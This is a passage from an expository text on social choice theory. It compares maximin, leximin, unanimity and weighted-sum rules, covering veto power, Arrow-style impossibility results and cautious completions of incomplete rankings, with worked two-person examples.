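Kurata and Nakamura define a family of rules for scores that run from 0 to 1, which includes both the sum and maximin. The group picks a weight set, which contains the weightings of the stakeholders it considers admissible, and scores each option by the lowest weighted sum that any weighting in the set gives.

If the set contains only one weighting, the rule is *relative utilitarianism*, a weighted sum of normalised utilities. If it contains every possible weighting, the rule is *relative maximin*, because the least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the worst-off person. Any closed and convex set between these extremes gives a *relative fair rule*.

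For example, suppose two options on a longer menu, S and T, have these normalised scores:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Equal weights only | Alice's weight from ⅓ to ⅔ | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.3 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

Alice is worse off than Bob under both options, so the least favourable weighting always gives her as much weight as the set allows. If her maximum weight is ⅔, S and T tie. The group chooses S if the range around equal weights is narrower than this, and T if it is wider. The wider the range, the more of the total the group will give up to help the worse-off person.

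All of the relative fair rules satisfy the Pareto principle, continuity and Sprumont's axiom, and their ranking of outcomes that are certain does not depend on the stakeholders' beliefs. These properties and two more axioms together define the family. Strengthening either of those two axioms leads to one of the family's extremes.

The first is *weak preference for mixing*, which requires a fair coin toss between two outcomes to rank at least as high as one of them. Maximin satisfies it, and so does the weighted sum, because it scores the toss exactly halfway between the two. Kurata and Nakamura get relative maximin by extending the axiom from fair coin tosses to every hedge between two outcomes, including bets on events whose probability Alice and Bob dispute. Suppose Z is on the menu and a bet delivers either X or Y. Alice is almost sure it will deliver X, and Bob is almost sure it will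 deliver Y. Each expects to get the outcome they like less, so the bet is worth about ⅓ to Alice and ½ to Bob. X gives them ⅓ and 1, and Y gives them 1 and ½. To rank the bet at least as high as one of these, the group has to ignore the higher number in that pair, as maximin does.

The second is *restricted certainty independence*, which requires independence only for mixtures with an outcome that is certain, and only when all the stakeholders have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura adapt it from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility*, where the decision maker considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. When the stakeholders share a utility function, a certain outcome gives them all the same score, as W did, so mixing with it can't change who is worst off. When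 their utility functions differ, a certain outcome may give them different scores, as Y did, and mixing with Y broke the tie between X and the gamble. If the axiom also applied in these cases, the group could no longer shift weight towards whoever is worst off, and only the relative utilitarian rules would be left.

The choice between the sum and maximin therefore depends partly on which mixtures should matter. Of the two stronger axioms, the one behind maximin seems harder to accept. It requires the group to welcome a bet that both Alice and Bob expect to go against them, and it is hard to imagine either of them asking for that.

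### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The most influential argument for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi had already used a similar device to defend utilitarianism. *The Ignorant Observer* (Gajdos and Kandil, 2006) traces the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi to how each treated people's ignorance of their position.

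Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. If she maximises expected utility, she then ranks societies by their members' average utility. Rawls thought that probabilities need some basis in known facts, and that a chooser behind the veil of ignorance has none. He added that the choice is unusually grave because it binds her family and descendants as well as her. He argued that she should therefore make the worst position as good as possible.

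Harsanyi objected that maximin lets a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweigh a loss of any size to any number of other people. Suppose one option gives Alice a utility of 0.30 and Bob 1, and another gives them 0.31 each. Maximin ranks the second option higher, although Alice gains only 0.01 and Bob loses 0.69. The ranking would be the same if a million more people lost as much as Bob.

Gajdos and Kandil built a formal model to see whether ignorance by itself favours either side. Their observer ranks options together with a set of probability distributions over who she might be. Complete ignorance is the set of all such distributions, so the model doesn't assume equal chances from the outset. They assume that her judgement doesn't depend on people's names, and that a mixture of two equally good options is no improvement if both have the same worst case. With some more technical axioms,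 she must score each option by

θ × (lowest score) + (1 − θ) × (average score),

where the scores are on the 0–1 scale and θ is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects her aversion to uncertainty. If θ is 0 the formula is Harsanyi's average, and if it is 1 the formula is Rawls's maximin. Impartiality is compatible with either, and with everything in between.

For two people, this is the same as a relative fair rule whose weight set is symmetric around equal weights. The range from ⅓ to ⅔, where S and T tied, corresponds to θ = ⅓. Rejecting Harsanyi's objection takes an extreme view, because in the example with 0.30 and 0.31, the observer chooses the first option unless θ is above about 0.97.

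Gajdos and Kandil think both extremes are mistaken. They argue against Harsanyi with an example from the economist Peter Diamond. One option gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, another gives Alice 0 and Bob 1, and a coin flip between them gives each an expected utility of ½. The average is the same in all three cases, so Harsanyi has to be indifferent, yet the coin flip seems fairer. They also draw on the economist Daniel Ellsberg's work on unknown odds. In their version, someone can bet €100 on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, or take €50 for certain. They say most people would take the €50. But anyone who dislikes risk would also prefer €50 to a bet with known even odds, so this example gives little reason to reject equal probabilities and is a weaker argument than Diamond's.

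Their argument against Rawls is more persuasive. An observer with θ = 1 treats not knowing who she will be as no better than knowing she will be the worst-off person. But someone given the choice would surely prefer the veil of ignorance to the certainty of being worst off, if there is any chance of ending up better off.

Rawls also argued that, because the parties behind the veil have to agree unanimously, each has a veto, and nobody has reason to block a principle that protects the least favoured. Gajdos and Kandil reply that this shows at most what a group of contracting parties would agree to, which may differ from what an impartial observer should prefer. The reply is weaker for a group such as Alice and Bob, who do have to agree. But they aren't behind a veil. Bob knows that he is Bob and that he prefers X, so he has a reason to block Y that he would lack if he might turn out to be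 Alice.

### Breaking ties

Maximin fails the stronger version of the Pareto principle. For example, it ranks an option that gives Alice 1 and Bob 3 equally with one that gives Alice 1 and Bob 5.

The usual way to break such ties is *leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin. It sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest scores first. If these tie, it compares the second-lowest, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. Here the second option wins, by 5 to 3. Leximin satisfies the stronger principle because an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody has the higher score at the first place where the sorted lists differ. It still can't separate X from Y when Z is missing and the scores run from 0 to 1, because both lists are then 0, 1.

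Leximin needs the same common scale as maximin, and its normalised form is called relative leximin. Kurata and Nakamura credit Sprumont with first characterising it for lotteries, using a complicated axiom called preference for compromise. Their own characterisation relies on the stronger version of preference for mixing, which covers every hedge.

Leximin gives up continuity. Suppose a series of options all give Bob 3 and give Alice 1.1, then 1.01, then 1.001, and so on. Each ranks above the option that gives Alice 1 and Bob 5, because its lowest score is higher. But the series approaches the option that gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, which ranks below that option. An arbitrarily small error in measuring Alice's utility can therefore reverse the ranking. No formula that gives each option a single number can reproduce the leximin ranking. Leximin also doesn't answer Harsanyi's objection, since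 the higher scores count only when the lowest ones are exactly equal.

Gajdos and Kandil's formula is another way to break ties. With θ at 0.9, and applied directly to these scores, it gives 1.1 to the option with 1 and 3, and 1.2 to the option with 1 and 5. The formula is continuous, but it ranks 1 and 5 above 1.05 and 3, so a large gain for Bob can outweigh a small loss for Alice, which leximin never allows.

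## Who can block what under each rule?

Both rules take a minimum over the stakeholders, but at different points in the calculation. The unanimity rule ranks x at least as high as y when

min over u in U of [u(x) − u(y)] ≥ 0.

The maximin rule does so when

[min over u in U of u(x)] − [min over u in U of u(y)] ≥ 0.

If x or y is a lottery, u gives its expected utility. To apply the first formula, the group calculates what each person would gain or lose by having x instead of y, and uses the lowest result. To apply the second, it finds the lowest score under each option and compares the two scores, which may belong to different people. If Alice and Bob get Y instead of X, Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 1, so the first formula gives −1 and the group does not rank Y at least as high as X. The second formula subtracts Alice's 1 under X from Bob's 2 under Y, which gives +1, so Y ranks higher.

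The lowest score under x minus the lowest score under y can never be smaller than the smallest gain anyone gets from having x instead of y. Suppose Р is the person who scores lowest under x. P's score under y is at least the lowest score under y, so P's gain is no larger than the difference between the two lowest scores. The smallest gain is no larger than P's. So whenever maximin ranks y above x, someone would lose by having x instead of y and could also object under unanimity. Many objections that count under unanimity, such as Bob's to Y, don't count under maximin.

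### Blocking a loss and blocking a low score

Under unanimity, each stakeholder can block any ranking in favour of a change that makes her even slightly worse off. If Y gave Alice 1,000 and Bob 2.99, Bob could still stop the group from ranking it above X, where he gets 3.

Under maximin, a person can block an option only if it puts her below a floor that some other option guarantees to everyone. The floor under X is 1, which is Alice's level, so she can block any alternative that makes her worse off than X does. Bob is 2 above the floor and has to accept any loss up to that amount. A person's protection therefore depends on how badly off she is to begin with, whereas unanimity protects everyone equally.

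Under unanimity, Alice and Bob can block each other, so X and Y stay unranked. Maximin doesn't allow this, because blocking X amounts to ranking another option above it.

Weymark (1984) notes in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that a finite list always contains at least one option that no other option beats, even if the ranking is incomplete. When the group has to pick from X, Y and Z, the unanimity rule eliminates Z and leaves X and Y. Bob can't eliminate Y by himself, because the group drops an option only when everyone agrees that another is at least as good and someone thinks it is better. He can keep X on the list, because it is his favourite and the group can't drop it without his agreement. He may still end up with Y if the group settles unranked pairs by tossing a coin. Under maximin, by contrast, one person's low score can eliminate an option.

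A group that finds either veto too strong can weaken it by limiting the weights that it admits.

### When the rules agree

The two formulas give the same number when y is an equal-score option. Suppose y gives everyone a score of c. Each person's gain from having x instead is then u(x) − c. Subtracting the same c from every score doesn't change whose score is lowest, so

min [u(x) − u(y)] = min u(x) − c = min u(x) − min u(y).

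The rules therefore always agree about whether an option ranks at least as high as one that gives everyone the same score. For example, suppose option E gives Alice and Bob 1½ each. Under both rules, Y ranks at least as high as E, because it gives them 3 and 2. X does not, because it gives Alice only 1.

The two rules may still differ on the reverse question, whether E ranks at least as high as X. Moving from X to E raises Alice's score by ½ and lowers Bob's by 1½. Bob can block this move under unanimity, so X and E are incomparable, but maximin ranks E above X because E's lowest score is 1½ and X's is 1. The proof doesn't cover this case because the group now subtracts X, which gives Alice and Bob different scores.

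The result also means that maximin ranks each option by the highest c such that everyone would accept the option in place of c for all. This c is the option's lowest score, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y. Danan calls the option that gives everyone this score an "egalitarian equivalent" and uses it to prove that certain axioms lead to maximin. Someone who knew only the group's unanimous verdicts on equal-score options could therefore work out how maximin ranks everything else.

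But she would have to know which options are equal-score options, and that depends on the common scale. When Alice adds 2 to all her scores, as in the first section, X becomes an equal-score option and E stops being one. On this new scale, the rules agree that Y does not rank at least as high as X.

### Measuring from the status quo

One way to choose the zeros is to score the status quo 0 for everyone, which makes it an equal-score option. Each person's score for any other option is then their gain or loss in utility compared with the status quo.

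| In force | X (Alice, Bob) | Y (Alice, Bob) | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | X |
| Y | −2, 1 | 0, 0 | Y |
| Z | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | X and Y tie |

Alice's preferences are the same in every row, and so are Bob's. When X is in force, maximin keeps X because Bob would fall to −1 under Y. When Y is in force, it keeps Y because Alice would fall to −2 under X. Since everyone now scores zero at the status quo, the equal-score result implies that maximin ranks an alternative at least as high as the status quo exactly when nobody loses by it. This choice of zero lets anyone block a change that would make them worse off, whereas the earlier veto depended on how low their score would be.

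This part of the calculation needs no common unit, because multiplying Bob's scores by a positive number can't turn a loss into a gain. The group does need one to choose among several improvements. With Z in force, X and Y tie because the smaller gain is 1 under each. Tripling Bob's scores raises his gains to 6 under X and 3 under Y, and Y wins.

The status quo also affects the choice when everybody wants to leave it. If Alice and Bob start from Z and can use a lottery, the maximin choice is a one-third chance of Y and a two-thirds chance of X, which gives each of them a gain of 1⅔. On their original scale, the maximin choice gave Y a two-thirds chance. Bob does better when the group measures gains from Z, because the 1 he has under Z, where Alice has 0, is no longer counted in his total.

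Whether the status quo is a good zero depends on why the group chose maximin. If the aim is to help whoever is worst off, the group has to know that Alice has 1 under X and Bob has 3, and recording both scores as 0 removes that information. Measuring from the status quo makes more sense if people are entitled to what they already have. But a group that takes this view has little reason to prefer maximin to unanimity when deciding whether to make a change, since the same changes are acceptable under both rules.

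### Bewley's rule

A group can also give the status quo a special role without changing anybody's scores. Bewley calls this inertia in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986). In his theory, a person who is unsure of the probabilities leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected utility under every distribution she considers. He says her choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary without this assumption.

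For a group, the stakeholders' utility functions replace the probability distributions. If X is in force, it stays because Bob would lose from a switch to Y, and if Y is in force, it stays because Alice would lose from a switch to X. Bewley's requirement is slightly stricter than the unanimity rule, because every evaluation has to improve, as in Evren's theorem. So if the gamble with a one-third chance of Y (otherwise Z) is in force, Alice's indifference between it and X is enough to block a switch to X.

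Bewley says that people who follow maximin over probability distributions would be much more willing to buy insurance than people who follow his rule. Suppose a farmer will have a utility of 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and she thinks the chance of a dry year is anywhere from 30% to 60%. Insurance would give her 6 in either case. Without it, her expected utility is 7.6 at the lowest chance of a dry year and 5.2 at the highest. Under maximin she buys the insurance, because 6 is more than 5.2. Under Bewley's rule she doesn't, because buying it would lower her expected utility by 1.6 at the lowest chance. If she already has the insurance, she keeps it under both rules, because cancelling would lower her expected utility by 0.8 at the highest chance.

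Being insured gives her 6 under every distribution, so it is an equal-score option. Under both rules, she should therefore keep her insurance if she already has it. If she doesn't have it, she should buy it under maximin but stay uninsured under Bewley's rule.

The evidence about how individuals behave doesn't clearly favour either rule. Bewley cites experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth on insurance against events of vague probability. Sellers asked for more than buyers offered, even when the event would hurt the buyer and not the seller. Bewley thinks this fits his rule better than maximin, but acknowledges that there are many other explanations. He also concedes that Ellsberg's experiments on unknown odds are consistent with maximin, and neither confirm nor contradict his own theory.

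Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that people keep the status quo when an alternative is incomparable to it. He considers this extra assumption consistent with rationality, but says that choosing the alternative would be equally rational. He argues that inertia simplifies life, because a person changes her plans less often and can ignore many new alternatives.

For a single person this is a reasonable defence, because whoever misses an opportunity also enjoys the simpler life. In a group, these may be different people. Bewley's rule protects people against losses from the starting point, however unequal it is. Suppose an option Q, which gives Alice −100 and Bob 3.1, is in force. Replacing it with X would leave Bob 0.1 worse off, so the group keeps Q. Maximin on the original scale would replace Q with Y, or with X if Y weren't available.

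Whoever sets the status quo therefore has a large advantage. He can choose any option that no alternative beats for everyone, and his objection alone is then enough to keep it in place. Bob would choose Q, or X if Q is unavailable, and Alice would choose Y. Neither could make Z last, because both would gain by leaving it. If he prefers the status quo to everything else, the others can't change it unless they offer him something in return.

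The group also has to decide what counts as the status quo. Bewley compares a new alternative with what the person had planned to do before it appeared, which may differ from what she is doing now. Suppose a town pays a subsidy that is due to end next year. On Bewley's definition, the status quo is that the subsidy ends, so extending it requires everyone's agreement. If the town instead treats the current payment as the status quo, ending it requires everyone's agreement, so each side would prefer the definition that gives it the veto.

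### Why vetoes are hard to avoid

A group that doesn't want to compare people's utilities might still hope to avoid giving everyone a veto, for example by letting a large majority overrule a single objector. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed how little room there is for this. He considered rules that turn the stakeholders' individual rankings into a group ranking, and imposed four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
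- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, meaning that the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular person. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. If one person ranks three options in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

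The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed escaping Arrow's result by giving up the transitivity of indifference. The group's strict preferences would still have to be transitive, but X could tie with Y, and Y with X⁺, even though X⁺ ranks above X. Gibbard (2014) proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, which he first wrote in the 1960s, that this leads to a "liberum veto oligarchy", a unique set of people who get their way whenever they all agree. Whenever two of them have opposite preferences, the whole group is indifferent.

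Weymark instead keeps full transitivity and gives up completeness. He also finds an oligarchy, but when its members disagree about a pair, the group leaves that pair unranked. If any member of the oligarchy strictly prefers x to y, the group does not rank y at least as high as x.

His proof starts with decisive sets. A set of people is decisive if the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever anyone else thinks. The set of all stakeholders is decisive, by Arrow's second condition. Since there are finitely many stakeholders, there is a smallest decisive set, G.

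The proof also needs a lemma. Suppose that for one pair of options, p and q, the group prefers p to q whenever everyone in a set of people S does and everyone else prefers q to p. Then S is decisive on every pair. To show this for two other options, a and b, suppose everyone in S ranks the four options in the order a, p, q, b. Everyone else prefers q to p, a to p, and q to b, but can rank a and b in any way. The group prefers a to p and q to b because everyone does, and it prefers p to q by assumption. By transitivity, it prefers a to b. Under Arrow's third condition, preferences involving p or q can't affect this result, so S is decisive on a and b. Similar arguments cover the pairs that include p or q.

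Now suppose that Alice belongs to G and strictly prefers x to y, but the group still ranks y at least as high as x. We can introduce a third option, w, and let people rank it as follows:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y, including Alice | x, then w, then y |
| Other members of G | x and y in their own order, then w |
| People outside G | w above both x and y |

Everyone in G prefers x to w, so the group does too. Since the group ranks y at least as high as x, by transitivity it prefers y to w. But only the other members of G prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. The group's preference on this pair matches theirs against everyone else's, so by the lemma they are decisive. This is impossible, because they form a smaller set than G. If Alice is the only member of G, then everyone prefers w to y, and the group's preference violates Arrow's second condition.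 Either way the assumption fails, so Alice has a veto. The same argument works for every member of G.

If G has more than one member, the group can't rank the pairs on which they disagree. A complete ranking therefore requires G to have only one member, which is Arrow's theorem. If the rule must instead treat everyone alike, G has to include everyone. Weymark shows that under the stronger version of the Pareto principle, the only such rule is the unanimity rule. So a group that accepts these conditions and won't compare utilities has to give everyone a veto.

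Weymark points out that this involves a trade-off, because the more people share the power to decide, the fewer pairs of options the group can rank. If each member is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is one half for two members, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Members of real groups usually agree more often than this, but a large group will still leave many pairs unranked.

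Knowing how strongly people feel doesn't help if the group can't compare one person's utilities with another's. Weymark notes that his results extend to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities in this case. Arrow's third condition lets the group use only the utilities of the two options it is ranking. Because the zero and unit of Alice's utility scale are arbitrary, her scores for two options show only which one she prefers. The group would need her score for a third option to say anything about the size of the difference.

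Weymark also shows that when everyone has a strict preference between two options, an oligarchy's ranking of them can depend only on those preferences, and not on which option is already in force. A group that favours the status quo, as Bewley's rule does, therefore has to apply that priority when it chooses, because it can't build it into its ranking.

Some people may prefer to give up another of Arrow's assumptions. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the problem to combining independence with what he calls fixity. Independence means that the group's choice doesn't depend on preferences about unavailable options. Fixity means that the choice always follows from a single group ranking, whichever options are available. Gibbard contends that Arrow's argument for independence undermines the case for fixity. Maximin with 0–1 normalisation violates fixity, since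 its ranking of X and Y depends on whether Z is available.

### When a position has the veto

Members of an oligarchy hold power as particular people, whatever their situation. If the group can compare people's utility levels, power can instead belong to a position, such as being the worst-off person. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers study rankings that use only comparisons of these levels. They require the ranking to be complete and transitive, to satisfy the stronger Pareto principle and not to depend on people's names. The ranking of any two options must depend only on people's scores under those two, and people who are indifferent among all the options must have no influence.

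Option S from earlier gives Alice 0.3 and Bob 1, and option T gives them 0.5 and 0.6. If only levels matter, the group can use only the order of these four scores, which from lowest to highest is Alice under S, Alice under T, Bob under T and Bob under S. As long as that order stays the same, the group must give the same verdict whether Alice's gain from T is tiny and Bob's loss is huge, or the other way round.

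The verdict can't be a tie. If it were, raising Bob's score under S from 1 to 1.1 would make S better than T, by the stronger Pareto principle and transitivity. But this change wouldn't affect the order of the four scores, so the verdict would still have to be a tie. The group must therefore always side with the worse-off person in conflicts of this kind, or always with the better-off person. The second policy leads to *leximax*, which works like leximin but compares the highest scores first. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with an axiom of "minimal equity", which leaves only leximin.

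A conflict between two people is enough to settle conflicts among many. Suppose a third person, Emma, joins Alice and Bob, and the group can move between these options:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1½ | 3 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Between the first and second options, only Alice and Bob disagree. Alice is worse off than Bob under both, so the group sides with Alice and prefers the second. Between the second and third, only Alice and Emma disagree, and the group again sides with Alice and prefers the third. By transitivity, the group prefers the third option to the first, although Bob and Emma each lose 2 and Alice gains only 1. With more people, the chain has more steps, and Alice's gain can be as small as we like.

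D'Aspremont and Gevers credit this kind of argument to the economist Peter Hammond, who acknowledged the influence of Steven Strasnick. Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) states the general principle that if a group settles every conflict between two people equitably when everyone else is indifferent, then under Arrow-like conditions all its choices are equitable in the same sense. This makes the two-person case a good place to test one's intuitions. Anyone who would let Alice win against Bob, however small her gain and however large his loss, has already accepted the consequence that Harsanyi objected to.

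D'Aspremont and Gevers describe leximin as dictatorship by a rank, where the dictator is the lowest position whose score differs between the two options. *Possibility Theorems with Interpersonally Comparable Welfare Levels* (1980), by the economist Kevin Roberts, also covers dictatorship and single-focus rules.

Plain maximin compares options only by their lowest scores, which can leave everyone without a veto. If Emma scores 0 under both X and Y, and no one scores lower, the two options tie, so neither Alice nor Bob can block anything. Under leximin, the group then compares the next-lowest scores and chooses Y, as it would without Emma. Her presence makes no difference under the unanimity rule either, because she doesn't object to any ranking of X and Y.

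D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the group compares gains and losses instead of levels, the other axioms lead to ranking options by the sum of utilities. No person or position then has a veto, because a large enough gain to others can outweigh any loss. They think that once a group compares people's utilities at all, finding out who is worse off is not really easier than measuring gains, though they admit it might seem so. Harsanyi similarly argues that a group able to compare levels can also compare gains, so the theorem doesn't require such a group to use leximin.

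The maximin rule also compares options by what the worst-off person gets under each, and that person can differ between options. If the group chooses Y, Bob is worse off than Alice and would rather have X. But X would give Alice 1, which is less than the 2 Bob gets under Y. Being worst off under Y doesn't let Bob block it unless some other option has a higher floor.

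## Can the maximin rule complete an incomplete ranking?

The unanimity rule protects everyone from losses but leaves many pairs unranked. A group that has to choose anyway can look for a completion, which is a complete ranking that preserves every comparison in the incomplete one.

Maximin completes the unanimity rule if a verdict means that one option ranks at least as high as another. If nobody scores lower under x than under y, the lowest score isn't lower under x either, so maximin also ranks x at least as high as y. It doesn't keep every strict verdict, because it ties an option that gives Alice 1 and Bob 5 with one that gives Alice 1 and Bob 3.

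A group could try to repair this by following unanimity wherever it ranks one option strictly above another and maximin everywhere else, but the resulting ranking wouldn't be transitive. Suppose a third option gives Alice 3 and Bob 1. Alice and Bob disagree about how it compares with each of the two options just mentioned, and all three have a lowest score of 1. The third option would therefore tie with both of the others, even though one of those ranks above the other. Leximin is transitive and also keeps unanimity's strict rankings.

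### One completion among many

Many other rankings also complete the unanimity rule. Suppose option E gives Alice and Bob 1½ each. The unanimity rule ranks Y above E but doesn't rank X against either of them.

| Rank options by | X | Y | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's score | 1 | 3 | 1½ | Y, E, X |
| Bob's score | 3 | 2 | 1½ | X, Y, E |
| The sum | 4 | 5 | 3 | Y, X, E |
| The lowest score | 1 | 2 | 1½ | Y, E, X |
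| The highest score | 3 | 3 | 1½ | X and Y tie, then E |

All five put Y above E. Even a group that always follows Bob's preferences agrees with the unanimity rule wherever he and Alice agree. So completing the unanimity rule is no reason to prefer maximin to the sum, or to Bob's own preferences. The group needs some further principle for ranking the options on which Alice and Bob disagree.

### When in doubt, take the sure option

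Such a principle comes from the theory of choice under unknown probabilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a decision maker who knows how much she values each outcome but not how likely it is. She has two rankings. Her objective ranking contains the comparisons she can convince others are right. Her subjective ranking contains the choices she will make, which others can't convince her are wrong. The objective ranking is usually incomplete, but she still has to decide, so the subjective ranking is complete.

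Both rankings are transitive and continuous, and both rank one option at least as high as another if it does at least as well whatever happens. They differ in other respects. In the table below, a sure option is one that gives the same result, or the same lottery with known odds, whatever happens.

| | Objective ranking | Subjective ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it must rank | Pairs of sure options | All pairs |
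| Independence holds for mixtures with | Any option | Sure options |
| Resulting rule | Unanimity over a set of probability distributions | Lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions |

Independence is weaker for the subjective ranking because mixing bets can create a hedge. Suppose someone knows nothing about how a coin is weighted. One bet gives her a utility of 1 if it lands heads, and another gives her 1 if it lands tails. She can't defend a preference for either, so if she has to choose, she may treat them as equal. If each bet is then mixed half and half with the heads bet, the heads bet stays the same, but the tails bet becomes a hedge with an expected utility of ½ however the coin lands. She can reasonably prefer the hedge, although independence would require her to treat it as equal to the heads bet. Gilboa and colleagues keep independence for mixtures with a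 sure option because these hedge neither bet.

The rule for the subjective ranking is Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem from 1989. It also assumes that a half-and-half mixture of two tied options ranks at least as high as either. Nothing so far connects the two rankings, which could rest on unrelated sets of probabilities. Two more axioms connect them:

- *Consistency*: if the objective ranking puts one option at least as high as another, so does the subjective ranking.
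- *Caution*: if the objective ranking does not put an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one, the subjective ranking puts the sure option at least as high as the uncertain one.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given the other axioms, these two hold exactly when both rankings use the same set of probabilities and the same utilities. The assumption about mixing tied options is then unnecessary, because it follows from caution. A slightly stronger version of caution, called default to certainty, ranks the sure option strictly higher. With that version, the subjective ranking only has to be assumed complete, transitive and continuous, because its other properties follow from the remaining axioms.

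For example, the farmer from the previous section has an expected utility between 5.2 and 7.6 without insurance, depending on the chance of a dry year. Suppose staying uninsured ties with a sure utility of c in her subjective ranking.

If c were above 5.2, staying uninsured would be worse than c under some of the probabilities she considers. She couldn't defend ranking it at least as high as c, so by default to certainty she would rank c strictly higher, and there would be no tie. Staying uninsured is at least as good as a sure 5.2 under every probability, so by consistency she ranks it at least as high as 5.2. If c were below 5.2, she would therefore rank staying uninsured above c, and again there would be no tie. So c must be 5.2, her lowest expected utility from staying uninsured. She therefore buys the insurance, which gives her 6.

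Caution makes her consider the whole range of chances of a dry year, from 30% to 60%. Consistency alone would let her use the lowest expected utility over a narrower range, such as 35% to 45%. Her lowest expected utility without insurance would then be 6.4, and she wouldn't buy insurance. If her subjective ranking had to satisfy independence in full as well as consistency, the range would shrink to a single probability.

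Gilboa and colleagues treat consistency as essential to their interpretation but call caution much more demanding. They acknowledge the common complaint that it is unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case when the set contains every probability that the hard evidence allows. They note that what counts as hard evidence is partly a matter of choice, like the significance level in a statistical test. So a farmer who finds the rule too cautious can first narrow her range of probabilities. She then has to decide how far to narrow it, and caution does not determine that.

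### Caution in a group

Danan adapts this approach to groups by replacing probability distributions with weightings of the stakeholders, and sure options with options that have the same score for every stakeholder. The group again has two rankings, one that is coherent because it satisfies independence and one that is decisive because it is complete.

The coherent ranking puts x at least as high as y when every weighting in the group's weight set gives x at least as high a weighted sum of utilities as y. Danan derives it from the Pareto principle, independence, continuity and Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how people evaluate those two. Danan also assumes that the group isn't indifferent among all options. The proof resembles the one for utility sets, with people's gains and losses in place of changes in probability, and weightings in place of utility functions.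 If the set contains every weighting, the coherent ranking is the unanimity rule.

The decisive ranking scores each option by its lowest weighted sum, as the relative fair rules do:

V(x) = min over θ in Θ of [θ₁u₁(x) + … + θₙuₙ(x)],

where Θ is the weight set and θᵢ is stakeholder i's weight. If Θ contains every weighting, this is maximin. The decisive ranking satisfies independence only for mixtures with an equal-score option.

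Consistency again connects the two rankings, along with an axiom Danan calls *egalitarian default*. If the coherent ranking does not put an option at least as high as an equal-score option, the decisive ranking puts the equal-score option at least as high as the other. Given the other axioms, the two axioms hold exactly when the rankings share a single weight set. Danan presents this as a two-stage decision, in which the group follows the coherent ranking first and uses the decisive one only if the coherent ranking leaves the options uncompared.

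Bob can block a direct move from X to Y in the coherent ranking, but he can't block either step of a move that goes through a lottery. A lottery with a 20% chance of X, a 60% chance of Y and a 20% chance of Z gives Alice and Bob each an expected utility of 2. Y gives Alice 3 and Bob 2, so neither does worse with Y than with the lottery, and Y ranks at least as high as the lottery. X gives Alice only 1, so the group can't agree that X is at least as good as the lottery, and egalitarian default puts the lottery at least as high as X. By transitivity, Y ranks at least as high as X.

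Egalitarian default also rules out the other completions in the table. Ranking by the sum, the highest score or Bob's score puts X above E, even though Alice prefers E. Ranking by Alice's score puts Y above an option that gives each of them 2½, even though Bob prefers that option. Ranking by the lowest score never puts an option above one that gives both the same score if either of them prefers the equal option.

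A group can prefer the fairer lottery in Diamond's example without going as far as maximin, because a weight set that contains only some weightings is enough. The lottery is a coin flip that gives either Alice or Bob a utility of 1 and the other 0. If the group admits weights on Alice from 0.4 to 0.6, the weighted sum of each outcome ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, while that of the flip is always ½. The coherent ranking therefore leaves the flip unranked against both outcomes, and egalitarian default then favours the flip.

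Caution is harder to justify for a group than for the farmer. She doesn't know which probability is right, and a sure option protects her whichever it is. Alice and Bob already know what they would get from X and from E. If the group chooses E over X, Bob loses 1½ so that Alice can gain ½, and this doesn't protect him from any risk. The case for egalitarian default must therefore rest on the value of equality, which Bob may not accept. He can also dispute the common scale on which E gives them equal scores.

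Some economists don't think a group should fill every gap in its ranking. Kurata and Nakamura consider requiring a social planner to reserve judgement about two options whenever no individual can compare them. If such a pair exists, any complete ranking violates this requirement. Alice and Bob can each compare every pair, so the requirement doesn't stop them from using maximin.

An incomplete ranking can be recovered after the maximin rule completes it. An observer who sees only the complete ranking can keep the verdicts that hold no matter which third option is mixed into both options, and in what proportion, and discard the rest. Gilboa and colleagues report that when the complete ranking uses the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, the remaining verdicts are exactly those on which all the probabilities in the set agree. The same test reveals Bob's objection to Y. Maximin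 ranks Y above X, but the lottery with a two-thirds chance of Y showed that mixing both with Y can reverse the order, so the observer discards this verdict.

### How much weight it takes to keep a veto

The weight set determines how strong each person's veto is. As before, Y beats X exactly when Alice's weight is more than ⅓.

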